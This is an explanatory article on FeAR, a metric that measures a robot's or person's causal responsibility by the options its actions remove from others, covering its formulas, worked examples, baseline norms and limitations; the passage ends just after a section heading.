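# Model-agnostic responsibility metrics: measuring responsibility without a model of how agents behave

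## What does it mean to measure responsibility without a model of behaviour?

A responsibility metric measures how far one agent brought about what happened to another. Engineers want such metrics for settings where robots, automated cars and people share space. A metric could help establish who did what to whom after a crash or near miss, and a machine could also use it to plan its own path. Most of these metrics need an estimate of how the agents were likely to behave. A few are presented as not needing one, chiefly feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), which a group at Delft University of Technology developed in papers from 2023 to 2026.

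*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a robot that makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian slows down to make room, and they don't collide. She chose to slow down, so her path over those few seconds is her own doing, but it is partly the robot's doing as well. The question is how much of it is due to the robot.

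One way to answer is to estimate what she would have done if the robot had stayed out of her way. Suppose recordings from the same corridor show nine people in ten walking on at a steady pace. Then the robot very probably changed her speed, and an analyst can work out by how much. But if she was reading her phone, and people who do that tend to slow down at that spot anyway, the robot's share of the responsibility shrinks. The robot made the same turn in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of her habits.

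The other way is to ignore her habits and consider what she could have done. We list every way she could have sped up, slowed down or turned in the next moments, and remove those that end in a collision. We then repeat this for an imagined robot that kept going straight. George and colleagues define the robot's causal responsibility for her trajectory as the share of options that the real turn removed, which is 30 percent in their version of the scene. The phone makes no difference to this figure. Oddly, neither does her slowing down, so the robot would get the same figure if she had walked straight into it. The figure concerns how much choice the robot left her, and whether that counts as responsibility depends on which kind of responsibility one means.

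### Causal responsibility, and what it leaves out

Lawyers and philosophers have sorted these kinds for a long time. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with four main senses:

- Causal responsibility: being a cause of what happened.
- Role-responsibility: having tasks or duties that come with a position, as the robot's engineer has a duty to test its collision avoidance.
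- Legal liability: being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation.
- Moral responsibility: being the author of an event, so that others can reasonably ask for one's reasons, and in some cases deserving blame for it.

On their account, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. A negligence claim also requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm within the duty's scope. Moral authorship requires a real possibility of acting otherwise and some ability to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires a failure to meet a duty or an ordinary standard of care.

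The robot in the corridor can meet very few of these conditions. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues hold that such systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The robot can be a cause and have tasks, but any further responsibility falls to people and companies, and may fall on them unfairly. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that a list of someone's duties does not specify how much they influenced the outcome, and that the human contribution is hard to isolate when people and machines decide jointly.

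Formal definitions show most clearly how far blame can differ from causation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness based on what the agent believed before acting, specifically how much more likely the action would make the bad outcome than some alternative would. The blame is lower if the alternative would have required a sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people blame him for Tom's death, although he could have prevented it. Intention is defined separately and depends roughly on whether the agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome.

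If a cyclist made the same turn as the robot, the pedestrian would lose the same options, so FeAR would be the same. Blame would depend a great deal on whether the cyclist saw her and whether there was a child on the other side, but neither fact would change FeAR. George and colleagues accept this, and their claim for the metric seems suitably limited. They consider only behaviour that an observer can see, and suggest running the metric over large sets of traffic recordings to flag scenes for experts, who would then look into knowledge, motive and law.

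Unlike the legal idea of a cause, FeAR is a matter of degree. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a threshold, in which something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. FeAR also applies to the pedestrian's trajectory whether or not harm occurs, so a near miss gets a value just as a crash does.

It also matters whether responsibility concerns the past or the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about the past, to do with praise and blame, or a question about duties. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) describes forward-looking responsibility as the expectation that an agent will comply with a duty to bring something about. In the FeAR papers, the phrase instead means causal responsibility for an action that the agent has not yet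 taken. For example, a robot about to turn could score each possible turn by the options it would leave the pedestrian.

But to measure forward-looking responsibility, the robot has to predict what the others will do, and George and colleagues say that prediction models should supply those actions. So the claim to need no behavioural model fully holds only for backward-looking responsibility, where everyone's actions are already on record.

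### Agents, joint actions, policies and counterfactuals

An agent here is anything in the scene that chooses actions, such as a robot, car or person. An action is what an agent does during one short time window. In the 2025 paper, an action is an acceleration whose strength and direction stay constant throughout the window. The earlier *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a move of some number of cells across a grid. The joint action lists what every agent does in the same window, such as the robot turning and the pedestrian slowing down. The metric assumes that agents choose simultaneously, so no agent responds to another's action in the same window.

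A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A camera over the corridor records joint actions but not policies, because a policy also covers situations that did not come up. In a simulation, the policy is known because a programmer wrote it. For example, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, make agents cross an intersection aggressively in one set of runs and gently in another. Nobody knows the pedestrian's policy, so a measure that needs it has to use an estimate, while FeAR needs only the joint action.

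A counterfactual compares what happened with what would have happened had some agent acted differently, so it requires a choice of alternative action. In the usual textbook cases the alternative is not to act, as when someone doesn't throw a stone. A robot in a corridor doesn't have that option, because standing still is also an action and may block the way more than driving on would. The 2023 paper therefore introduces a baseline action, the one normatively expected of the agent, and compares the real action with it.

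A counterfactual also has to specify what everyone else does in the imagined case. In a well-known example that Halpern uses, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy waits with his own rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the simple comparison fails to identify her as a cause. The assumption that Billy would have thrown is a very small behavioural model. The definition of causation Halpern uses avoids the problem by letting the analyst hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, in which case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

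FeAR holds the other agents fixed in a similar way. The analyst replaces the robot's turn with its baseline action and leaves every other agent's recorded action unchanged. If a second pedestrian was walking behind the first, the analyst doesn't have to guess how he would have reacted to the baseline action. Ignoring his possible reaction is probably harmless over a second or so, but it gets harder to defend as the window grows.

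### Three things called a model

Measuring responsibility without a model of behaviour still requires a model of how bodies move and collide, to find out which of the pedestrian's options end in a collision. The 2025 version of FeAR treats agents as point masses that face no particular way, puts a square box around each one to check for collisions, and stops any agent that hits something. This rather simple model of motion suits pedestrians and robots that can move in any direction, but George and colleagues say that applying it to vehicles will take further work.

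The metric also needs an account of what agents ought to do, which supplies the baseline action. The FeAR papers call this action the *move de rigueur*. It might be to keep one's speed and direction, stay put, or give way to the left. The right move depends on the setting, since standing still is fine in a supermarket aisle but very bad conduct in the fast lane of a motorway. The move de rigueur is a norm, so counting how often people follow it does not settle whether it is the right one.

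A behavioural model describes what agents are likely to do, for example that seven in ten people swerve left at a certain spot, or that a certain make of robot always brakes for obstacles. An analyst can assume such a model, learn it from data, or read it from a program. A model-agnostic measure gives up only this kind of model. George and colleagues call FeAR model agnostic in 2025, meaning that it is "not dependent on assumptions of how agents are likely to behave". The 2023 paper had already used the term for a framework that was not meant to describe human behaviour.

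The same equations can serve as a norm or a behavioural model, depending on how they are used. The social force model, for example, is a standard way to simulate pedestrians, in which each one heads for a goal and is repelled by the others. It is a behavioural model when used to predict a pedestrian's next step. In several of their examples, George and colleagues instead use it to set the baseline, where it serves as a norm. This use is fine, but it means a description of how people usually walk can affect the result, so anyone reading a FeAR value should ask where the baseline came from.

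The 2023 paper states that it treats all of an agent's actions as equally likely. A sceptic could object that this is also a behavioural model, and a bad one. The best reply is that the metric counts options without predicting which will be taken, and the robot's figure stays the same whichever option the pedestrian takes. However, this does not show that all options deserve equal weight.

The term "model-agnostic" has a different meaning in machine learning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use it for methods that explain a trained model's predictions while treating the model as a black box. Their method, LIME, alters an input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple explanation to the results. They apply it to two very different classifiers that judge the sentence "This is not bad", and present both explanations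 as weights on words.

LIME ignores the model's inner workings but depends completely on what the model does, so its explanation may change if the classifier is replaced. FeAR doesn't use the robot's control program at all. Replacing that program would leave the FeAR value unchanged as long as the robot made the same turn in that window and the baseline stayed the same.

### Why do without it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for automated driving that prescribes a proper response for each vehicle and assigns responsibility to those who deviate from it if something goes wrong. The 2023 paper objects that people vary, so in mixed traffic a human driver may not know the proper response or may not be capable of it. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to a norm, but the same variation also makes it harder to predict what a driver will do.

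Predictions of behaviour are also least reliable in the situations where investigators most need them. Crashes are rare, and so are robots that make U-turns in front of pedestrians. A model trained on ordinary walking will have few such scenes in its training data, perhaps none, so its estimate of what this pedestrian would otherwise have done is mostly extrapolation. Even plentiful past data may be a poor guide because, as George and colleagues note, automated vehicles sense, decide and move differently from the human drivers whose habits shaped the existing rules.

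Some measures built for people who work with automation separate the human's contribution from the machine's. FeAR treats every agent alike, so an analyst can apply it to a crowd of people and robots in a shared space without first sorting them. If each agent needed a behavioural model, a pedestrian's model would come from data and a robot's perhaps from its code, and an error in either model would shift the comparison between the two agents.

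George and colleagues also call FeAR more objective than a method of planning paths for automated vehicles that relies on probabilities of behaviour. It would be safer to call FeAR easier to reproduce, since two analysts who use the same recording, motion model and baseline will get the same number. But they may well disagree about which baseline to use. FeAR also leaves out whatever they know about how the pedestrian was likely to behave. If the robot's turn blocked only a sudden leap sideways that hardly anyone would make, FeAR still counts the loss of that option in full.

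## How can responsibility be measured by the actions left open to others?

FeAR divides the number of options the acting agent removed by the number its baseline action would have left. George and colleagues defined it in 2023 for a grid of square cells, where one can count the options. In 2025 they extended it to agents that move continuously.

The metric is based on the intuition that if an agent's action leaves another agent with no feasible move, the first should bear total responsibility for the other's state. If the action changes nothing for the other agent, it has no influence. Between these extremes, removing more options should mean more responsibility. The metric uses a fraction instead of a count because an agent in a dead end has few moves whatever the others do, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for limits imposed by the walls.

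### The formula on a grid

Each agent occupies one cell. In one time window it can stay still or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 actions. The program moves all agents at once and checks for collisions. Agents that collide stop in the last safe cell they reached. A move that would take an agent off the map also counts as a collision.

Call the acting agent i and the affected agent j. N is the number of feasible actions j has, given what all the others actually did. B is the number j would have had if i had taken its baseline action and everyone else had acted as they did. Then:

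FeAR of i on j = Z( (B − N) / (B + ε) )

To find N, the program tries each of j's 17 actions against the others' recorded actions and counts those that end without a collision. It finds B the same way, but with i's action replaced by the baseline. The value is positive if i took options away, meaning i was assertive, and negative if i opened up options, meaning i was courteous. An agent that follows its baseline always gets zero.

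The term ε is a tiny positive number that prevents a division by zero when B is zero. Z clips the result to the range from −1 to 1, so anything below −1 becomes −1 and anything above 1 becomes 1. (The 2026 paper by George and colleagues prints this function with its minimum and maximum swapped, and as printed it returns −1 for every input.)

For one agent's effect on another, the clipping only changes values below −1, because N can't be negative and so the fraction can't exceed 1. If i's baseline would have left j one option and i's real action leaves five, the fraction is −4, which is clipped to −1. Every action that at least doubles j's options gets −1, so FeAR can't rank very courteous actions against each other, though that probably matters little to someone investigating a crash.

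If B and N are both zero, so is FeAR. In 2025 George and colleagues presented this as a virtue because it fits the principle that nobody should be responsible for what they could not have avoided. If no action by i would have kept j from colliding, the baseline wouldn't have either, so i gets zero. But i also gets zero when its actual action and the baseline both leave j without options, even if some third action would have saved j.

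An agent's responsibility for its own trajectory has a separate formula:

FeAR of i on itself = Z( N / (M + ε) )

Here N is the number of feasible actions that i has, and M is the number it would have had if the others had taken their baseline actions. George and colleagues call this quantity feasible action-space *remaining*, which has the same abbreviation as feasible action-space *reduction*. It appears on the diagonal of the table that shows each agent's effect on every other. A value of 1 means that the agent has at least as many feasible actions as it would if the others followed the norms, and 0 means that the others have left it none. The upper limit of the clipping does matter here, since an agent with courteous neighbours may have more than M feasible actions.

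### Two agents on a lane

The simplest example in the 2023 paper has two agents on a lane one cell wide, with "stay" as the baseline for both. There are two free cells to the left of agent 1, one between the agents, and at least four to the right of agent 2. If agent 2 stays, agent 1 has four feasible actions: two cells left, one cell left, stay, or one cell right. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six: one cell left, stay, or one to four cells right.

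Now agent 1 moves one cell right, agent 2 moves one cell left, and they collide. Agent 1's move takes the middle cell, so agent 2 can no longer go left and its options fall from six to five. The FeAR of agent 1 on agent 2 is (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17. Agent 2's move likewise reduces agent 1's options from four to three, so the FeAR of agent 2 on agent 1 is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25.

The two agents made mirror-image moves into the same cell and each removed one of the other's options, yet agent 2's value is 50% higher than agent 1's because agent 1 had fewer options to begin with. This difference is defensible, since losing one option matters more to someone who has few. But agent 2 did nothing worse than agent 1, so it would be a mistake to read the two values as shares of fault.

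George and colleagues also let the agents move apart, and let both move right:

| Moves | Agent 2's options (baseline 6) | Agent 1's options (baseline 4) | FeAR of 1 on 2 | FeAR of 2 on 1 | Left to agent 1 | Left to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 7 | 5 | −0.17 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Both right | 5 | 5 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Towards each other | 5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

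(The last two values in the bottom row follow from the formula. The text of the paper has them the wrong way round.)

When both agents move right, agent 1 crowds agent 2, while agent 2 makes room for agent 1. So the sign depends on both an agent's action and its position relative to the other agent. It also depends on the baseline, since some of these signs would reverse if the norm were moving on instead of staying.

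### The continuous version

People don't move in whole cells, and they have infinitely many ways to speed up or turn. George and colleagues handle this in 2025 by describing an action with two numbers, the size of an acceleration and its direction. The size runs from zero to some maximum and the direction covers the full circle. The calculation for one acting agent and one affected agent then goes as follows:

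1. Take every agent's position and velocity at the start of the time window, the fixed obstacles, and the acceleration each agent chose.
2. Calculate the path each agent would follow with that acceleration, ignoring collisions for now.
3. Cut the window into short intervals. For each interval, draw a square box around the agent at the start and another at the end, and take their convex hull, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around both boxes. If an agent's hull overlaps another agent's hull or an obstacle, that is a collision. The colliding agent goes back to its last safe position and stays there.
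4. Lay out all the accelerations open to the affected agent as a rectangle, with size along one side and direction along the other, and cut the rectangle into equal cells.
5. Test each cell. Its four corners are four accelerations, which give four paths. Draw one hull around all four in each interval. If that hull touches another agent or an obstacle in any interval, the whole cell is infeasible.
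6. Add up the areas of the cells that remain.
7. Replace the acting agent's acceleration with its baseline, repeat the test, and put the two areas into the formula in place of N and B.

Without the hulls, the checks could miss a collision in which a fast agent passes through another between them. A cell counts as safe only if every action in it is safe, so a cell in which almost all the actions are safe still counts as lost. Smaller cells reduce this error, but halving both sides of each cell means testing four times as many.

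George and colleagues describe comparing "hypervolumes", which is equivalent to counting cells because all the cells have the same area. The continuous formula is therefore the grid formula with a much longer list of options.

The definition of "feasible" is also left open. In the cases studied, an action is infeasible if it ends in a collision, but an analyst could also exclude near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules. Under the collision-based definition, brushing someone's shoulder and hitting them at full speed are equally infeasible.

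In the robot and pedestrian example, the baseline for both is to keep their speed and direction. The robot removed 30 percent of the pedestrian's options, a FeAR of 0.3. Most of these were gentle accelerations, the options closest to walking on as before. Her FeAR on the robot is −0.1 because she slowed down, which made the robot's feasible area 10 percent larger. On the diagonal, the robot has the full value of 1 and she has 0.7.

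George and colleagues take the 0.7 to mean that she has only 70 percent of the causal responsibility for her own path. But the 0.7 adds no information beyond the 0.3, because with only two agents both formulas use the same pair of areas, so the two values must add up to one. With more agents they need not, and when two agents block a third in the same way, all the values for the third agent can be zero. FeAR values therefore shouldn't be treated as shares of a fixed total.

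### What changes the value and what doesn't

George and colleagues made up twelve short scenes to see how the continuous metric behaves. They based the scenes on a list of common conflicts over space, in which one agent obstructs another, paths merge or cross, or two agents meet head-on with or without room to go round. In all twelve, the baseline is for an agent to keep its speed and direction.

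In three of the scenes, agent 1 follows agent 2. In the first, agent 1 slows down and agent 2 pulls away, and each has a FeAR of −0.1 on the other. In the second, agent 1 speeds up instead. This halves agent 2's options, because agent 2 can no longer slow down without crashing, and agent 1's FeAR rises to 0.5. In the third, agent 1 speeds up again, but agent 2 brakes lightly and they crash. Agent 1's FeAR is still 0.5.

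As with the pedestrian who slowed down, the affected agent's own action doesn't change the FeAR values of other agents on it. This is because the program works out agent 2's feasible area by replacing its real action with each of its alternatives in turn. In another group of scenes, one agent approaches agent 2 from behind and another cuts across in front. Agent 2 can brake and get hit from behind, pass through the gap, or speed up and hit the agent in front. The other two agents have FeAR values of 0.2 and 0.1 on it in all three versions. A safety analyst may well want this, because a dangerous manoeuvre gets the same value even when luck or quick reactions prevent a collision.

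It causes trouble when George and colleagues consider who should pay for damage. In the scene where agent 2 brakes and the two agents crash, agent 1 has a value of 0.8 for its own trajectory and agent 2 has a FeAR of 0.2 on it. George and colleagues conclude that agent 1 is more responsible than agent 2 for agent 1's collision. For agent 2's collision, the values are 0.5 and 0.5. Because FeAR treats each agent's collision separately, they suggest that dividing the costs vehicle by vehicle could help.

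But agent 1's value of 0.8 depends only on what agent 2 did. Agent 1 accelerated into the agent ahead, but its value would still have been 0.8 if it had braked as hard as it could. The value measures how much room agent 1 had but not how well agent 1 used it, which anyone dividing up repair costs would surely also want to know.

Obstacles usually raise the FeAR value. When George and colleagues put walls beside the two agents in the following scene, agent 1's FeAR on agent 2 rose even though both agents moved as before. The lane example shows why. If a barrier on the right leaves agent 2 with three options instead of six (move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right), and agent 1 moves into the middle cell, agent 2 has two options left. Agent 1 still removed just one option, but its FeAR is 0.33 instead of 0.17. This seems reasonable, because crowding someone against a wall is worse than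 crowding them in an open field.

Restrictions on the affected agent amplify the FeAR value when the obstacle and the acting agent block different options. George and colleagues state this amplification as a general rule, which is too strong. If the obstacle already blocks the options that the acting agent would have taken away, the acting agent does not reduce the affected agent's options any further. For example, if the barrier is in the middle cell of the lane, agent 1's FeAR on agent 2 falls to zero.

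Slowing down can be assertive, though people commonly blame whoever speeds up. In one pair of scenes, the paths of two moving agents cross. Agent 1's FeAR on agent 2 is 0.1 if agent 1 brakes, because it stays in the way for longer, and −0.2 if it accelerates, because it clears the crossing sooner. The result depends on timing. If agent 1 were going to reach the crossing well after agent 2, braking would probably leave agent 2 more room.

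FeAR can also be calculated for agents whose paths never meet. Traffic researchers often use time-to-collision, the time until two road users hit each other if they continue as they are, or post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Neither measure is defined for two agents who accelerate past each other on parallel paths, but FeAR is, because each agent's presence rules out some sideways moves for the other. In George and colleagues' hypothetical example of this, the agent that accelerates harder has a FeAR of 0.2 on the other, whose FeAR on it is 0.1.

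FeAR has been proposed as a measure of safety that works in any traffic situation, with the convenience of one number for overtaking, crossing and passing. But a useful measure of safety has to reflect how likely crashes are, and none of the FeAR papers compares the metric with crash rates.

### The gains its authors claim

FeAR's formula has no learned parameters, so it needs no training data, which is an advantage over responsibility measures trained on recorded traffic. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) trains a neural network to allocate responsibility in scenes with varying numbers of agents. The network worked well on synthetic and real driving data, and its predictions on the real data matched the researchers' intuitions. However, most agents in the real data drove at a constant velocity, so the data contained little variety in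 how responsibility is divided. Because FeAR doesn't depend on such data, an analyst can calculate it as easily for an unusual scene as for an ordinary one.

George and colleagues also count FeAR's graded values as an advantage over logical definitions, which only classify an agent as responsible or not. They compare FeAR with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which a driver who departs from the prescribed response to make room for somebody can still be responsible if a collision follows. If we use the prescribed response as the baseline instead, FeAR distinguishes departures that reduce others' room from those that increase it, so a driver can get credit for doing better than the rules require.

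Equal treatment of humans and machines is another claimed advantage, but the 2025 version takes it further than most people would want. It gives all agents the same range of accelerations, so a pedestrian and a delivery robot have the same maximum, even though a real pedestrian can stop within a step and a loaded robot perhaps can't. George and colleagues say that anyone applying the metric to real trajectories should account for what the agents can do. This requires facts about each type of agent, though still not about how it usually behaves.

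George and colleagues most often recommend using FeAR to screen traffic recordings, and in 2023 they tried something similar on a small scale. They generated 10,000 random scenes with four agents on a lane ten cells long, where each agent could stay or move one to four cells right. For each scene, they squared each agent's FeAR on every other agent and added up the squares. They then looked at the lowest and highest totals.

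In the lowest-scoring scene, all the agents effectively stayed still. In the highest-scoring scene, three of the four moved right at top speed, each pressing on the one ahead and making room for those behind, and there was no collision. The method found the scene in which the agents depended on each other most, but a safety team might not consider a line of agents moving smoothly together a problem. Squaring also makes the values for courteous behaviour positive, so such behaviour can produce a high total. George and colleagues suggest looking for large positive values to find assertive behaviour, which would probably suit a safety team better.

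### Computing cost

Screening only makes sense if the metric takes little enough computation, and the papers are not very clear on whether it does. George and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes the metric impractical in real time. They gave no running times, but they ran all their examples, including the 10,000 scenes, on an ordinary laptop.

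The formula itself doesn't seem to require computing time to grow exponentially with the number of agents. To fill in the whole table for k agents on the grid, the program must find each agent's options in the real scene, with each other agent in turn set to its baseline, and with all the others set to their baselines. With 17 actions per agent, this takes 17 × k × (k + 1) trial runs, which is 1,224 for eight agents and about 4,600 for sixteen. Each run also takes longer in a crowd, since more pairs of agents can collide. Total computing time therefore rises fairly steeply, but much more slowly than exponentially.

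Computation grows exponentially with the number of agents if one calculates FeAR for every possible joint action, of which eight agents have about seven billion, or for every possible group of agents. Screening recordings requires neither, because each recorded window has only one joint action. The continuous version takes more computation per agent, since cells replace the 17 actions and each cell must be checked in every interval. Screening recordings overnight still seems likely to be practical for small scenes.

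FeAR is harder to use on a moving robot, because the calculation must be repeated for each action being considered. George and colleagues say the continuous version takes a lot of computation and is not ideal for real-time use. They suggest running the slow calculation on many scenes and training a fast program to reproduce the values. The method would then need training data again, although the program would learn a formula from it rather than how people behave. The program could still be wrong in scenes unlike those in its training data, where the slow calculation would be safer.

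### One window at a time

FeAR covers a single time window and ignores everything before it. Suppose a car swerves in front of another and then drives on at a steady speed. The swerving car is assertive in the window when it swerves. In the next window it keeps its speed and direction, so if that is the baseline, its FeAR is zero by definition. The driver behind still has hardly any room to speed up, but the metric now treats the car in front as part of the given situation. George and colleagues leave a version for sequences of actions to future work.

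FeAR also depends on the length of the window. A longer window gives each acceleration more time to end in a collision, so the feasible area can only shrink. This happens for both the real action and the baseline, so FeAR may rise or fall. George and colleagues advise choosing parameters that fit how far ahead the agents plan, which is sensible but doesn't specify an exact length. Two analysts with the same recording and baseline could still get different values if one used a window of one second and the other three.

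The point-mass model counts sideways moves among a car's options, even though a car can't slide sideways. These extra options are included in both B and N, so they can raise or lower FeAR, depending on how many of them the other agent blocks.

### Evidence from constructed scenes

All the evidence in the FeAR papers comes from scenes the researchers constructed. The 2023 paper has small grid examples and the random lane scenes. The 2025 paper adds the twelve conflicts, a head-on meeting under different norms, and a hypothetical near-gridlock of eight agents. In 2026 George and colleagues simulated eight agents at an intersection, producing 250 cases for each of three styles of movement. The agents neither learned nor reacted to one another, and the researchers say that this and the grid limit how far the results apply to the real world. No later study seems to have calculated FeAR on recorded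 trajectories.

Constructed scenes are a fair way to check that a formula does what its designers intended, and FeAR mostly does. The researchers judged the results against their own intuition about who was being assertive, and they chose scenes where this was fairly easy to see. In 2023 they wrote that a formal evaluation might later be necessary to learn how robust the metric is and how it affects safety.

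Measures trained on data or built into models that predict movement have gone further in this respect. *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* defines responsibility as how far an agent takes the welfare of others into account, and tests the idea in a simulation study on nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic. The study shows that recordings suitable for such a test exist, but not that FeAR would do worse, because FeAR measures causal responsibility, which is a different quantity.

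The constant velocities in the driving data of *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* suggest that running FeAR on similar recordings would give mostly zeros. With "keep your speed and direction" as the baseline, every agent at constant velocity has a FeAR of exactly zero on everyone else. This would be convenient for screening, but a proper test would need many hours of traffic to collect enough other cases. Real tracking data also jitters, and people change pace in the middle of a window, so many agents who were simply walking straight on would get small values above or below zero. Nobody has yet worked out how large a value has to be before it is meaningful.

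## Which assumptions remain when the behavioural model is removed?

The baseline is probably the largest assumption left in FeAR. In 2023, George and colleagues showed how much depends on it by returning to their example of two agents on a lane and changing only the baseline. Besides "stay", they tried "move one cell right", which suits a lane where nobody should stop, and "move two cells right".

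If the norm is to stay put, agent 1's move one cell right has a FeAR of 0.17 on agent 2, because it leaves agent 2 five options instead of six, and the move counts as assertive. If the norm is to move one cell right, agent 1 has complied and its FeAR is zero. If the norm is to move two cells right, complying would have left agent 2 only four options, so agent 1's FeAR is −0.25 and the same move counts as courteous.

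The option counts in the paper give these values for all four moves:

| Move | Norm: stay | Norm: one cell right | Norm: two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 moves left | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Agent 1 moves right | 0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent 2 moves right | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Agent 2 moves left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When both agents move right, agent 1 is the assertive one under "stay" and agent 2 is under "two cells right", so an investigator asking which of them crowded the other would get opposite answers. The signs for moving left are the same under every norm, with agent 1 making room and agent 2 taking it. An investigator who isn't sure which norm applies could therefore calculate FeAR under each plausible one and rely on the sign only where it is the same under all of them.

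The norm doesn't affect how FeAR ranks one agent's possible moves by their effect on one other agent. The norm sets how many options the affected agent would have had, and FeAR compares the number each move leaves with that same baseline, so a move that leaves more options never gets a higher value than one that leaves fewer. But when the values are averaged over several affected agents, the norm can change which move ranks best, because each affected agent has its own baseline.

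George and colleagues (2023) set one condition for norms, that no collisions should happen if every agent follows them. They also assume that every agent knows the norm. All three lane norms meet the collision condition, so it can't determine which one to use. It also can't determine who has priority at an intersection, because a norm can give priority to the cars on either road.

### Three norms for a head-on meeting

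In 2025 George and colleagues ran a similar test on the continuous version. Agent 1 walks towards agents 2 and 3, who are coming the other way as a pair. The agents can behave in three ways:

- They yield: the pair splits to let agent 1 through, and agent 1 slows down.
- They don't yield: everyone keeps closer to their original speed and direction.
- They yield to the left: the pair moves to its left together, and agent 1 swerves to its own left.

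Each way of behaving serves once as what the agents did and once as the norm, which makes nine combinations. George and colleagues discuss the signs of the FeAR values between agent 1 and each member of the pair:

| What the agents did | Norm: yield | Norm: don't yield | Norm: yield to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded | Zero | All courteous | Agent 1 courteous to 2 and assertive to 3; agents 2 and 3 assertive to 1 |
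| Didn't yield | All assertive | Zero | Similar, with slightly larger positive values |
| Yielded to the left | Agent 2 courteous to 1; the rest assertive | Same signs, different sizes | Zero |

Some of this matches common sense. If everyone is supposed to pass on the left, a person who politely steps to the right takes the room the other person was counting on.

The results in the bottom row are harder to defend. Agent 3 swerves sharply left but still counts as assertive towards agent 1, because the comparison gives agent 3 its baseline action, a gentler swerve, while agent 2 keeps its real one. Agents 2 and 3 would then collide and stop halfway, leaving agent 1 more room than it really had. So agent 3 counts as assertive because it did not crash into agent 2. Similarly, agent 1 counts as assertive towards agent 3 because, under its baseline action, it would have hit agent 2 and stopped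 before it could crowd agent 3.

The imagined scene behind a FeAR value can contain a crash, despite the condition that norms shouldn't produce collisions. That condition covers the case where all agents follow the norm together, whereas the formula gives one agent its baseline action and leaves the others with the actions they really took. George and colleagues explain the resulting values without treating them as a fault. It would be sensible to flag every such value, since few people would accept a crash as the standard for judging someone's conduct.

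### Is the baseline a norm or a forecast?

The three ways of walking in the head-on case and the baselines in the eight-agent near-gridlock all come from the social force model of pedestrians. In some cases, George and colleagues' version also pulls each agent towards a lane. They make agents yield to the left by shifting the lanes sideways and making this pull three times as strong as it is for agents that don't yield. In 2023 they had cited the same model among theories that explain and predict how people move, so a description of behaviour is being used again, this time as a norm.

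They respond that a baseline states what an agent ought to do and doesn't predict what it will do. They suggest that a lawyer could treat the baseline as a move that carries no blame, a psychologist as the quick and intuitive move, and an engineer as the default or fail-safe action of an automated system. Ideally, they write, a baseline would fit all of these descriptions. But which move is quick and intuitive is a fact about people, and a lawyer may well blame them for making that move.

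The papers' wording also shifts between the two ideas. The 2025 paper calls the baseline "normatively expected" in one section and "normally expected" in the next. In 2026, George and colleagues wrote that the baseline represents "expectations of how agents would act". "Expect" can mean "require" or "predict", as when a teacher expects homework on Monday but also expects that half the class won't do it.

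One way to tell whether a baseline is a norm or a prediction of behaviour is to ask what evidence would change it. Suppose new recordings from a corridor show that most people push straight through when they meet someone. If the baseline is a norm of yielding, it stays the same and most people count as assertive. If the analyst refits the social force model to the recordings and uses the result as the baseline, pushing through gets a FeAR of zero and anyone who yields counts as courteous. That second baseline depends on a behavioural model, even if the analyst calls it a norm.

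By this test, the baselines in the 2025 paper are norms, if slightly odd ones. George and colleagues chose settings that produce each style of walking, and they don't report fitting them to recordings. The baseline is also a single action by the acting agent, with no probability attached, so FeAR still needs no estimate of what the affected agent would have done. This defence holds for the paper's own examples, but it wouldn't hold for someone who used an existing fitted model because it was the easiest way to get a baseline for every scene. On a road where everyone speeds, such a baseline would give a typical speeding driver a FeAR of about zero.

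Some facts about people belong in a norm. George and colleagues wrote in 2023 that baselines should fit human behaviour and cognitive capacity. They gave the example of drivers trained to stop at an intersection, for whom driving straight through would be an inappropriate norm. This is reasonable because it concerns what people can do and have been taught to do, rather than how often they do it.

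There is no agreed way to choose a baseline. George and colleagues call the design of acceptable baselines an open challenge and suggest a participatory process that draws on several fields. Formal rule sets such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could supply some baselines for traffic. In their 2026 simulations, George and colleagues used "stay" as the baseline for every agent in every scene, including agents whose goal was to cross an intersection. A fixed baseline makes the scenes easy to compare, but "stay" seems an implausible standard for how agents ought to act at an intersection.

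### What counting options implies about likelihood

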